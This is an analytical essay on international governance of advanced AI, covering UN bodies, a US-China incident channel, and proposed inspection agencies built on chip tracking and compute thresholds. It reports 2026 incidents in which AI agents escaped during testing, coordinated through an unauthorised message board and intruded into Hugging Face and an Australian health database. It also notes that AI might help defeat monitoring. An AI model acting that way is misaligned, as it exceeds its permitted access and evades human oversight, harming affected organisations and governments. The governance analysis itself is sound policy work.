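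The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and still had too few in 2025. It requires its parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and it leaves parties some freedom in how they apply it to companies.

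China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In September 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the organisation had been set up in Shanghai and was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, according to Xinhua. Fu invited more countries to join. Such a body could run shared tests or keep a register of incidents, but it is unclear whether this one will.

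### Five tasks for advanced AI

These institutions and the UN bodies cover parts of five tasks that matter especially for advanced AI:

| Task | Who does some of it | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Network of state institutes; the Panel, which reviews published results | Decide which tests governments everywhere should accept |
| Incident reporting | The EU and California, for their own authorities | Tell the government of another affected country |
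| Crisis communication | The United States and China, which are setting up a channel; a UN directory of cyber contacts | Answer an urgent question about an AI system |
| Safety baselines for developers | The EU, by law; companies, through their Seoul promises | Hold American and Chinese developers to the same minimum |
| Uses that cross the civil-military line | UN talks on military AI; the Panel, for civilian AI | Assess the same model for both kinds of use |

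Institutes need to coordinate their testing even when each does its job well. Suppose a model breaks into a practice server in 10 percent of its attempts, each independent of the others. An institute that allows one attempt will find a success rate of 10 percent. An institute that allows 20 attempts and counts any success will find about 88 percent, because the chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent. Both results are correct, but they might lead one government to accept the model and another to reject it. In joint exercises, the network has found that small differences in test setup can change the result considerably.

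Researchers from rival countries seem able to agree on what to study. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed after a meeting in Singapore in May. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance, and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, but nobody from the American one. One priority is tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. But the contributors spoke only for themselves, and agreeing on a research question is much easier than accepting a foreign institute's verdict on a domestic company.

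The clearest gap is in incident reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Neither law requires anyone to inform a government in Africa or Asia. By contrast, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a disease outbreak as a possible international emergency.

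Casper and Mindermann list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks as a priority. The OECD published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, so the main gaps are a requirement to report and a designated recipient for the reports.

An incident report can wait a day or two, but in a crisis governments need to reach each other within hours. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents comes fairly close to meeting this need. Since 2024, more than 100 states have named diplomats and technical experts for it. A government could use the directory after an attack by an AI agent, since it can ask about an intrusion without knowing what caused it. But states do not have to answer, and a contact who knows how to trace a hacker may not know how to find out what a company's AI agents were doing.

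A safety baseline is a minimum that every developer must meet, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Guterres called for something similar on 22 September 2026, a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. At the same meeting, President Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". The baseline is therefore missing at least as much because of disagreement as because of poor coordination, and a better form or a new phone line would not fix that.

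A baseline that leaves out one of the leading countries would also not work for long. Casper and Mindermann estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. If only one of the United States and China required safeguards, people could get similar capabilities without the safeguards within about a year. That year could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to fix their software.

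Military uses fall to other forums, including the expert talks on autonomous weapons and the General Assembly's recurring talks on military AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Separating civilian and military forums works reasonably well for a targeting system that only an army would buy, but badly for a general-purpose model, because a company can sell the same model to a bank and an air force, and no international body is allowed to examine both uses.

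### Who learned about the 2026 intrusions

In its September brief, the Panel could describe the July attack on Hugging Face only because the two companies and METR had published what they knew. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia learned of this only months later, according to a headline linked from The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

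No UN body was entitled to be told about either case. The Panel may only analyse existing research, and the Dialogue has no procedure for reporting incidents. Members of the institutes' network can share what they know, but the network does not oblige them to. The Council of Europe's treaty encourages its parties to exchange information but does not require them to notify the victim.

The EU and California could have received reports under their own laws if the incidents were serious enough, which is debatable for agents that escape during testing and do limited damage. Neither law would have required anyone to notify the Australian government. Australia could have passed its own reporting law, but that would help only if a developer in San Francisco obeyed it, so this part of the problem does need several governments to solve.

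Police have the power to investigate a break-in and ask a foreign police force for help, as they do with human hackers. Under the UN Charter, any member can also bring a situation that might endanger peace to the Security Council, but an intrusion into a statistics database is nowhere near serious enough. The United States could also veto any binding decision about an American company.

A quick warning would still have let Australian officials check whether the agent had copied or changed any records, and let other agencies with the same software look for the same weakness. Such a warning should probably be confidential at first, because a public one might tell criminals about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. It would not have prevented the intrusion, and preventing it was the developer's job.

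### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Britain organised the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States organised the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea planned another for September 2025. At that meeting, David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and peace that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025.

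The meeting on 23 September 2026 dealt with the safety of advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. France convened the meeting and argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to get. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, Xinhua reported.

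The heads of three AI companies also spoke. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to "establish common standards" for testing. States have left similar tasks unassigned. Common standards would also serve the companies' interests by binding their competitors too, but that does not make the request a bad one.

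Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded by warning against a "drift toward global governance". In his view, worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it through a new global structure. He did not object to international talks unless they ended in international control, and he wanted America's allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

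China's ambassador, Fu, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards, so that a global framework with broad support could emerge soon. According to Xinhua, he also called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said people must always make the final decision in military uses. Fu defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticized unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported that he repeated much of this in a Council debate on 24 November, where he warned against "overstretching the concept of national security".

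China asks for global rules and the United States rejects them, but their positions are closer on China's own models. Much of Fu's speech was about access to technology and freedom from American restrictions. Shared rules of the kind he described could help Chinese companies sell abroad, and he did not publicly offer to let foreigners test unreleased Chinese models. Russia's deputy ambassador was more explicit about his country's limits, saying that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should involve governments and rest on consensus.

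Others were more willing to give the Council or another forum a role. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that the Council should prepare for a disaster before one happens. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it too works by consensus, so Britain would have to persuade the government that had just refused.

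Even an agreed Council would have trouble acting. Two weeks before the meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* identified five weaknesses:

- The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
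- Its members have not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace.
- It makes little use of AI in its own work, for example in monitoring sanctions.

The third weakness matters a great deal for AI agents. The Council is used to asking which state attacked which, but in the Hugging Face case it was at least unclear whether any person had meant to attack anyone. The centre does not expect the permanent members to agree on a new body for AI, so it recommends more realistic steps, such as regular briefings. The Panel could give these briefings, but only on civilian AI.

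### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington while diplomats in New York argued about global governance. By 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping's state visit ended, both governments had announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November.

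Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met. The public record therefore consists mainly of the two governments' statements about what they agreed. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), while Beijing calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Chinese statement covered the whole summit in one page, and ABC News described it as "light on details" in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

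On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that direct channels would let the United States and China promptly warn each other about a serious AI incident, and that talks should prevent misunderstandings (Sputnik, *美财政部长*, 2026). But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channels or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

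*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives a longer list of open questions. These include what counts as a major risk, which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how soon and with what information, and what happens if a government does not report an incident. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September and that the two sides would discuss specifics in November.

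These details determine whether the channel is useful. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network at night, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could not tell whether it was a failed experiment or an attack by the US military. A call within the hour could prevent retaliation. But the American official on duty could make that call only if the company had noticed the escape and reported it, and the Australian case suggests this can take months.

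The Chinese side must also believe the call. A government caught spying could falsely blame a runaway AI agent, so the channel would work much better if the caller could offer evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions and actions. Companies might not want to share those records with a rival power, but governments could agree in advance on a small set of facts to hand over, such as when the agent escaped, which systems it entered and whether it was still running.

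It is unclear whether the AI talks between China and the US planned for November took place. The first round was part of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although officials from the two countries had also met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The next round was still due on 17 November, and a photo caption published a week later with Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for November. Abiri thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them, and would be much harder to agree on.

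### Small groups or all states

The channel is a decent argument for dealing with advanced AI in small groups. The two governments announced it within days of proposing it publicly, whereas UN members took eleven months to agree on the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue. Two governments can also share information that neither would share with the other 191 UN members. Companies in the United States and China build most advanced models, so a deal between those countries would cover much of the problem. Casper and Mindermann write that only coalitions of companies or countries can address many large-scale AI risks.

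Announcing the channel did not by itself close the gap. Two months later it still had no public rules, while the Panel had by then been publishing for nearly five months. A comparison of the two would be fairer once governments have used the channel in a real incident.

Both governments also acted more flexibly than they spoke. Kratsios had rejected global governance on Wednesday, and by Saturday the White House had agreed with China on a way to manage AI incidents. Fu had warned the Council against exclusive groups in the tech sector, and his government then made this agreement with only one other country. Neither government really contradicted itself, because an incident line does not limit anyone's AI development. But the agreement suggests that governments that oppose or distrust larger arrangements may accept practical tasks that are narrow enough.

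The main objection to small groups is that they leave out most of the countries an accident could affect. An agent can enter a network in Peru as easily as one in Shanghai, and Peru has no summit at which to ask for a channel of its own. Small groups may not even protect their own members. Australia is a close American ally and a founding member of the institutes' network, but none of the groups it belonged to required anyone to tell it about an intrusion into its own database, and it seems to have waited months to hear.

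A shared system for warnings would need the fewest channels. If each of the UN's 193 members wanted a direct channel to every other member, they would need 193 × 192 / 2, or 18,528 channels. If only the United States and China set up channels, with each other and with everyone else, they would need 383. A single office that received warnings and passed them on would need 193. The second option is plausible, since the two countries already have embassies nearly everywhere, but it would leave every small country dependent on its relations with the two powers. A shared office would treat countries more equally, but it would show sensitive reports to more people.

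The same reasoning does not apply to every task. Secret test results are safer with a few institutes that trust one another, and involving a hundred governments would not improve a difficult test. Safety baselines depend mostly on whether the United States and China want them. The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions, the US-China deal and the UN's universal processes as three efforts on different scales that might eventually come together in the UN. For now the UN's role is modest. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, thinks the UN is not leading but has not yet been excluded (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

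States can reach universal agreements quickly if the agreements require little of them and the need is obvious. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed the radiation. States opened a treaty for signature five months after the accident. It requires a government to notify affected countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of a nuclear accident that could send harmful radiation across a border. The treaty took effect a month later.

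An AI version of the treaty could be similarly short, with a definition of a serious incident, a deadline and a list of contacts. It would be harder to enforce, because radiation sets off alarms in other countries and an AI agent that is careful to avoid detection may not. It would also need national laws that make companies report to their own governments first. Both superpowers wanted the treaty in 1986, but the United States has so far agreed to warn only China.

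## An international agency with powers over advanced AI

A treaty on early warning would rely on each government to report its own AI accidents, and an embarrassed government might keep quiet. An international agency could check for accidents that governments had not reported. It would be a permanent organisation of states with three powers that no UN body for AI has today. It could set binding standards for its members, inspect whether they comply, and report those that do not. ITU's standards are voluntary, and the Panel cannot enter a company's data centre.

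When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, concludes that a country has broken its commitments, it informs its members and the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI agency would probably depend on the Council in the same way, so the United States and China could each veto sanctions against itself. Even without sanctions, a public report could hurt a company that wanted to sell its models abroad.

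### Four models for an agency

The most modest proposal comes from Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme. In *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a July 2026 opinion essay in PassBlue, he points out that the UN deals with how people use AI but has no staff where companies build it. Britain and the United States test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. He wants a small permanent UN unit to test models under similar agreements, starting with existing UN resources such as the International Computing Centre.

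This would not require a treaty, and developers might welcome it, since a good result from the UN could be worth more in Brazil or Indonesia than one from London. But the unit would have none of the three powers. A company could refuse to take part, or leave after a bad result. The unit would also need skilled staff while the UN is abolishing posts. The UN could begin more cheaply by sending a few experts to join the tests that national institutes already run.

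The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has more authority. Its members agree on minimum standards for pilots, aircraft and airports. Each country then certifies its own pilots and aircraft, and the others recognise the certificates if they meet the minimum. As the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI explains, a plane from New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit. ICAO audits the national authorities rather than inspecting planes itself. Airlines care about the standards because other countries can refuse to let their planes land.

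In an AI version, an American authority could license a model after tests that meet an international standard, and Kenya could accept the licence without repeating the tests. At the Security Council in September, Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). National authorities could issue the licences, as they do in aviation. However, most countries have an aviation authority, while very few have an office that could test an advanced model. The Advisory Body adds that civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, which is not true of general-purpose AI.

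European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. It has no power over anyone else's research. A similar laboratory for AI could study how to make advanced models safe, with far more computing power than universities have. Nabil, who works at a Washington think tank, writes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that Rishi Sunak supported the idea as Britain's prime minister. Nabil doubts that the UN should run such a laboratory. A few countries and companies have most of the expertise, so he thinks a group of like-minded, technologically advanced states might do better.

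CERN also publishes its results, but an AI laboratory could not safely publish a model that was good at attacking power grids. The laboratory would become much more powerful if governments agreed that nobody else could train the largest models, though someone would then have to check that nobody else was training them.

An international agency could oversee advanced AI through inspectors modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes a very strong version of this idea. It would ban large-scale training and let inspectors verify how owners use their AI chips. People could still use existing models such as ChatGPT.

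| Model | Binding standards | Inspections | Reports of breaches | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN testing unit | No | Only with the developer's consent | Test results, if the agreements allow it | A mandate and agreements with developers |
| ICAO | Yes, though members can declare exceptions | Of national authorities | Yes | A treaty and capable authorities in many countries |
| CERN | No | No | No | A treaty among willing states and a lot of money |
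| IAEA | Yes | Of sites and equipment | Yes, including to the Security Council | A treaty that includes the United States and China |

### When an agency would be justified

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI decided against recommending an agency in 2024. It had found in its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of verification and enforcement, and that states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization." But it named three developments that might justify one:

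- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which the Advisory Body did not see in the AI systems of 2024.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes loss of control look more plausible, although people stopped the agents. Investigators could trace them to OpenAI, so the incident is not an example of untraceable systems. Whether AI shows signs of superintelligence depends on how the term is defined, and there is no agreed definition.

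The Advisory Body also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. That warning is hard to reconcile with waiting for untraceable systems or signs of superintelligence, since the threat would already exist by then. If an agency takes several years to build, governments need to start work before they are sure they need it.

Some governments now want to go further than the Advisory Body. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier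 AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

Guterres made similar demands two months later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. He urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the necessary safeguards. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

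The technologies in this comparison have different kinds of oversight. National authorities approve most medicines, ICAO audits governments, and the IAEA sends inspectors into plants. Independent oversight of AI could mean any of these, and Guterres did not choose between them in the remarks that Xinhua reported. Nabil writes that Guterres had earlier supported a global AI agency. His vaguer call for independent oversight may help keep governments talking, but they will have to decide what powers the overseers will have.

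### The temptation to cut corners

The full argument for an agency has four premises:

1. Some harms from advanced AI cross borders.
2. If each country makes its own rules, it has a reason to cut corners.
3. Outsiders can verify whether developers follow shared rules.
4. The leading AI states would accept verification.

Some harms from AI clearly cross borders, as when OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government database. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a United Nations University paper by Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023), concludes that states cannot regulate AI independently. This is too broad, since a parliament can pass its own law against many of the harms the paper discusses, such as discrimination and surveillance. An agency makes most sense for the few severe harms that a country cannot prevent by regulating activity on its own territory.

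Suppose that thorough testing delays each new model by three months. If the United States and China both require it, neither falls behind. If only one does, its companies lose three months to their rivals on each model. Both governments might therefore choose not to require testing, even though each would prefer that both did.

Guterres warned in September of "a race to the bottom on AI safety" and said that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others.

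However, governments do not always put speed first, because they also have to protect their citizens, who may be the first victims of a careless developer. In June 2026 an American export-control decision led Anthropic to switch off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that all users had lost access. The United States was therefore willing to restrict one of its own leading companies without waiting for China to do the same.

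So the incentive to cut corners is real but can be resisted. The same episode also shows why other countries might not want to rely on Washington, since strict national rules can still ignore the interests of foreigners. Aerdts confirmed that Europeans had no say in the decision and no way to appeal. About two weeks later, according to PassBlue, the American government let around a hundred institutions, all of them American, use Anthropic's most capable model.

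### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear inspectors mainly check whether material is where a country says it is. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. Inspectors check the records, weigh containers and take samples. If they find only 510, the missing ten kilograms need an explanation. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or opened a container between visits.

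The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount a country might be able to make into a bomb. If that much unused, weapon-ready material goes missing, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month, because a country could turn the material into bomb parts within weeks.

Even for nuclear material, counting has limits. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, which is one reason inspectors don't rely on scales alone. Some physicists have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kilograms for a bomb. Inspectors may also never see a plant that a government has not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme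 alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

### What AI inspectors could count

Advanced AI also depends on physical equipment, because companies train models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Trained models are much harder to count than chips. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A trillion weights of two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

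| Nuclear inspections | Closest counterpart in AI | Can inspectors count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips | Yes, if they can follow chips from the factory |
| Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres | Large ones, but a small one looks like any other server room |
| Enrichment of uranium | Training runs | Only with access to the chips or reliable records |
| Finished bombs | Model weights | Hardly, because anyone who has them can copy them |

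Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by checking whether a plant has less than it should. This method wouldn't work if someone copied an AI model, because the original would still be in place. Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on what happens before the model exists.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips, because finding secret data centres appears difficult. A few suppliers dominate several steps of chip production, so an agency could record most new chips as they leave the factory. Owners would report where they keep their chips, and inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If an owner has declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This would work less well for chips that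 owners bought before the agency began keeping records.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are being used for. During large-scale training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange data, while answering users' questions needs much less communication between groups of chips. The draft treaty would therefore allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that a data centre could run a model but not easily train a large one. It also compares continuous monitoring of chips with the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance.

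The distinction is not perfectly reliable. Developers are learning to train models across distant sites with slower connections. Some training also consists largely of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts, which looks much like ordinary use from outside. Advanced AI might also help a developer cheat, for example by finding flaws in the monitoring software. According to the verification research, it may be very difficult to build a system that resists AI-assisted cheating.

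Inspectors could also examine how a developer works. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should build a system only if they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A company could set out this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Inspectors could check whether the company ran the tests it describes and kept the safeguards it promised. Judging whether the tests were good enough would be harder, because the science is still disputed.

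In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can restrict the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This seems right for large data centres that companies have declared. It is much less certain for a government determined to hide a project. Verification could still be worthwhile if it made cheating slow and expensive, but an agency should not promise to detect everything.

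### Why a computation threshold weakens

An agency could not inspect every training run, because students and small companies train models all the time. It might cover only runs above a certain amount of computation, such as the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but developers learn to achieve the same result with less computation.

Suppose an agency sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations because a model trained with that much computation is dangerous. Suppose also, for illustration, that better algorithms each year halve the computation needed for an equally dangerous model. Each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations per second. A developer trains for 100 days on chips it secretly takes from a declared stock of 100,000, of which inspectors check 300 at random.

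| Years after the agency sets the threshold | Calculations needed | Chips needed | Chance that inspectors find a chip missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,450 | 99% |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 360 | 66% |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 90 | 24% |

After one year, the developer can build the same dangerous model without crossing the threshold. After five years it needs only 90 chips, which could fit in an ordinary server room, where inspectors would probably miss them. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

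The agency could halve the threshold each year, but it would then cover more and more developers, including many whose models are harmless. It could also check more chips, at greater cost. A better approach is to use computation only to decide which models to test, and base the stricter rules on the results. The 21 governments seem to have meant something like this when they referred to capability thresholds. But these tests take place during or after training, when a dangerous model may already exist and someone may already have copied it.

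Inspections based on computation would therefore be most useful for monitoring the first developers to reach a new level of capability, who usually need the most chips. They would give other countries time to prepare, perhaps a few years, but could not keep the capability rare forever. Nuclear inspections have a similar weakness, since better bomb designs can require less plutonium, but the amount required does not halve every year.

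### Would the great powers let inspectors in?

The United States currently rejects international control of AI, and China has not publicly offered to open its laboratories, so the premise that the leading states would accept verification is false for now. The American government seems to prefer voluntary measures. In September, several top executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly about self-regulation.

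Accascina replies in PassBlue that an agreement on nuclear inspections also looked impossible in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union led in nuclear technology. He argues that the IAEA was founded four years later because both governments concluded that "mutual visibility was preferable to mutual opacity."

This account makes the nuclear precedent look more encouraging than it is. In its early years, the agency mostly inspected particular plants and materials that countries had placed under its supervision. In the 1970s, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, it began inspecting all the nuclear material of countries that had promised not to build bombs. The five recognised nuclear powers could choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and the agency did not let the Americans and Soviets inspect each other's weapons factories. An AI agency that copied this arrangement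 would inspect almost every country but not the two most important ones.

Other treaties provide better precedents. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows international inspectors to visit private chemical plants in the United States and China. So great powers can accept inspections, even of private companies. But these treaties banned weapons that their members had decided they could do without, and neither the United States nor China thinks it can do without advanced AI.

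The IAEA also offered countries help with nuclear energy, medicine and farming in return for accepting checks that they were not building nuclear weapons, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. An early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful uses did not work out as intended, but the bargain lasted, and 182 states have signed comprehensive inspection agreements.

A similar bargain for AI might give countries access to models and computing power if they accept inspections. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed regional pools of chips so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power, Xinhua reported. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said all countries should have the opportunity to build, test and use AI on their own terms. After June's export-control decision, a guarantee of access would probably appeal to some richer countries too.

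The countries that want access have few advanced laboratories to inspect. The nuclear bargain persuaded countries without a bomb not to build one, but an AI bargain would have to persuade the United States and China to open their existing laboratories to inspection. A pool of chips in the Caribbean gives them little reason to agree.

The United States and China might respond more to what each could learn about the other, or to the loss of customers abroad. If the EU, India, Brazil and a few dozen other countries admitted only models that met a common standard, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to accept inspections. Aviation standards work partly this way. The countries would all need to keep enforcing the standard while their own businesses complained about missing the newest models. That would be difficult, but it would not require the US government's permission.

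Governments could also start without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, isn't based on one. Its members review one another, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputation with banks and investors. The Advisory Body considers it a useful example for AI. Britain could try something similar when it leads the G20 in 2027, though a body based on peer review would struggle to uncover a secret training run.

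### The case against a single global regulator

Nabil mainly objects that one agency could not deal with everything people use AI for. Autonomous weapons are an arms control issue, facial recognition raises human rights questions, and poorer countries' lack of AI tools is an economic development problem. He thinks existing UN agencies should develop initiatives in their own fields and invest in their expertise. He also thinks voluntary frameworks are more likely to succeed than rules for everyone.

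This argument is convincing about AI as a whole, for much the same reasons that favour sectoral regulation within a country. It is less convincing about an agency that deals only with a few severe risks from advanced AI. Nabil mainly criticises proposals without a specific mandate, and accepts that some problems may eventually require new institutions. A mandate to check the security and testing of the largest training runs would be specific enough, and would leave medical software to health authorities.

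He also argues that governments agree much more about nuclear risks than about the long-term dangers of AI, and that AI has lower barriers to entry because data, algorithms and knowledge are easier to get than nuclear material. Disagreement about the dangers is still a serious obstacle. His point about barriers to entry applies mostly to smaller models. Building the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, so the first developers are relatively easy to find, but others can later use or copy the models.

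An agency might also serve the interests of a powerful government or of AI companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to an American regulator under the White House's control. A single president would find it harder to control an international agency with many member states. But a large contributor could threaten to withhold money, and companies could influence its standards because they employ most of the people who understand the technology.

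Inspections can also serve as a cover for spying. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information for itself. An AI company would similarly worry about an inspector who sees its unreleased model and training methods. The agency could reduce the risk by letting inspectors examine sensitive material only on the company's premises and limiting what they may take away. Rules on inspectors' later employment would also help, since a rival might otherwise hire an inspector for what he had seen.

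Finally, an agency could hold back useful AI or enforce outdated rules. A test that makes sense for today's models might be pointless in five years but still required, and large companies could afford it more easily than new ones. Aviation offers a partial solution. Its basic treaty, from 1944, contains the general duties, while ICAO keeps the technical standards in annexes that its council can change without a new treaty.

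An AI agency could likewise give each technical rule an expiry date. The agency would then have to justify renewing a test or a computation threshold, and developers would not have to wait for 193 governments to abolish it. However, a government that wanted weaker rules could block the renewal. It might be safest to keep an expired rule in force for a short fixed period while the agency's experts replace it.
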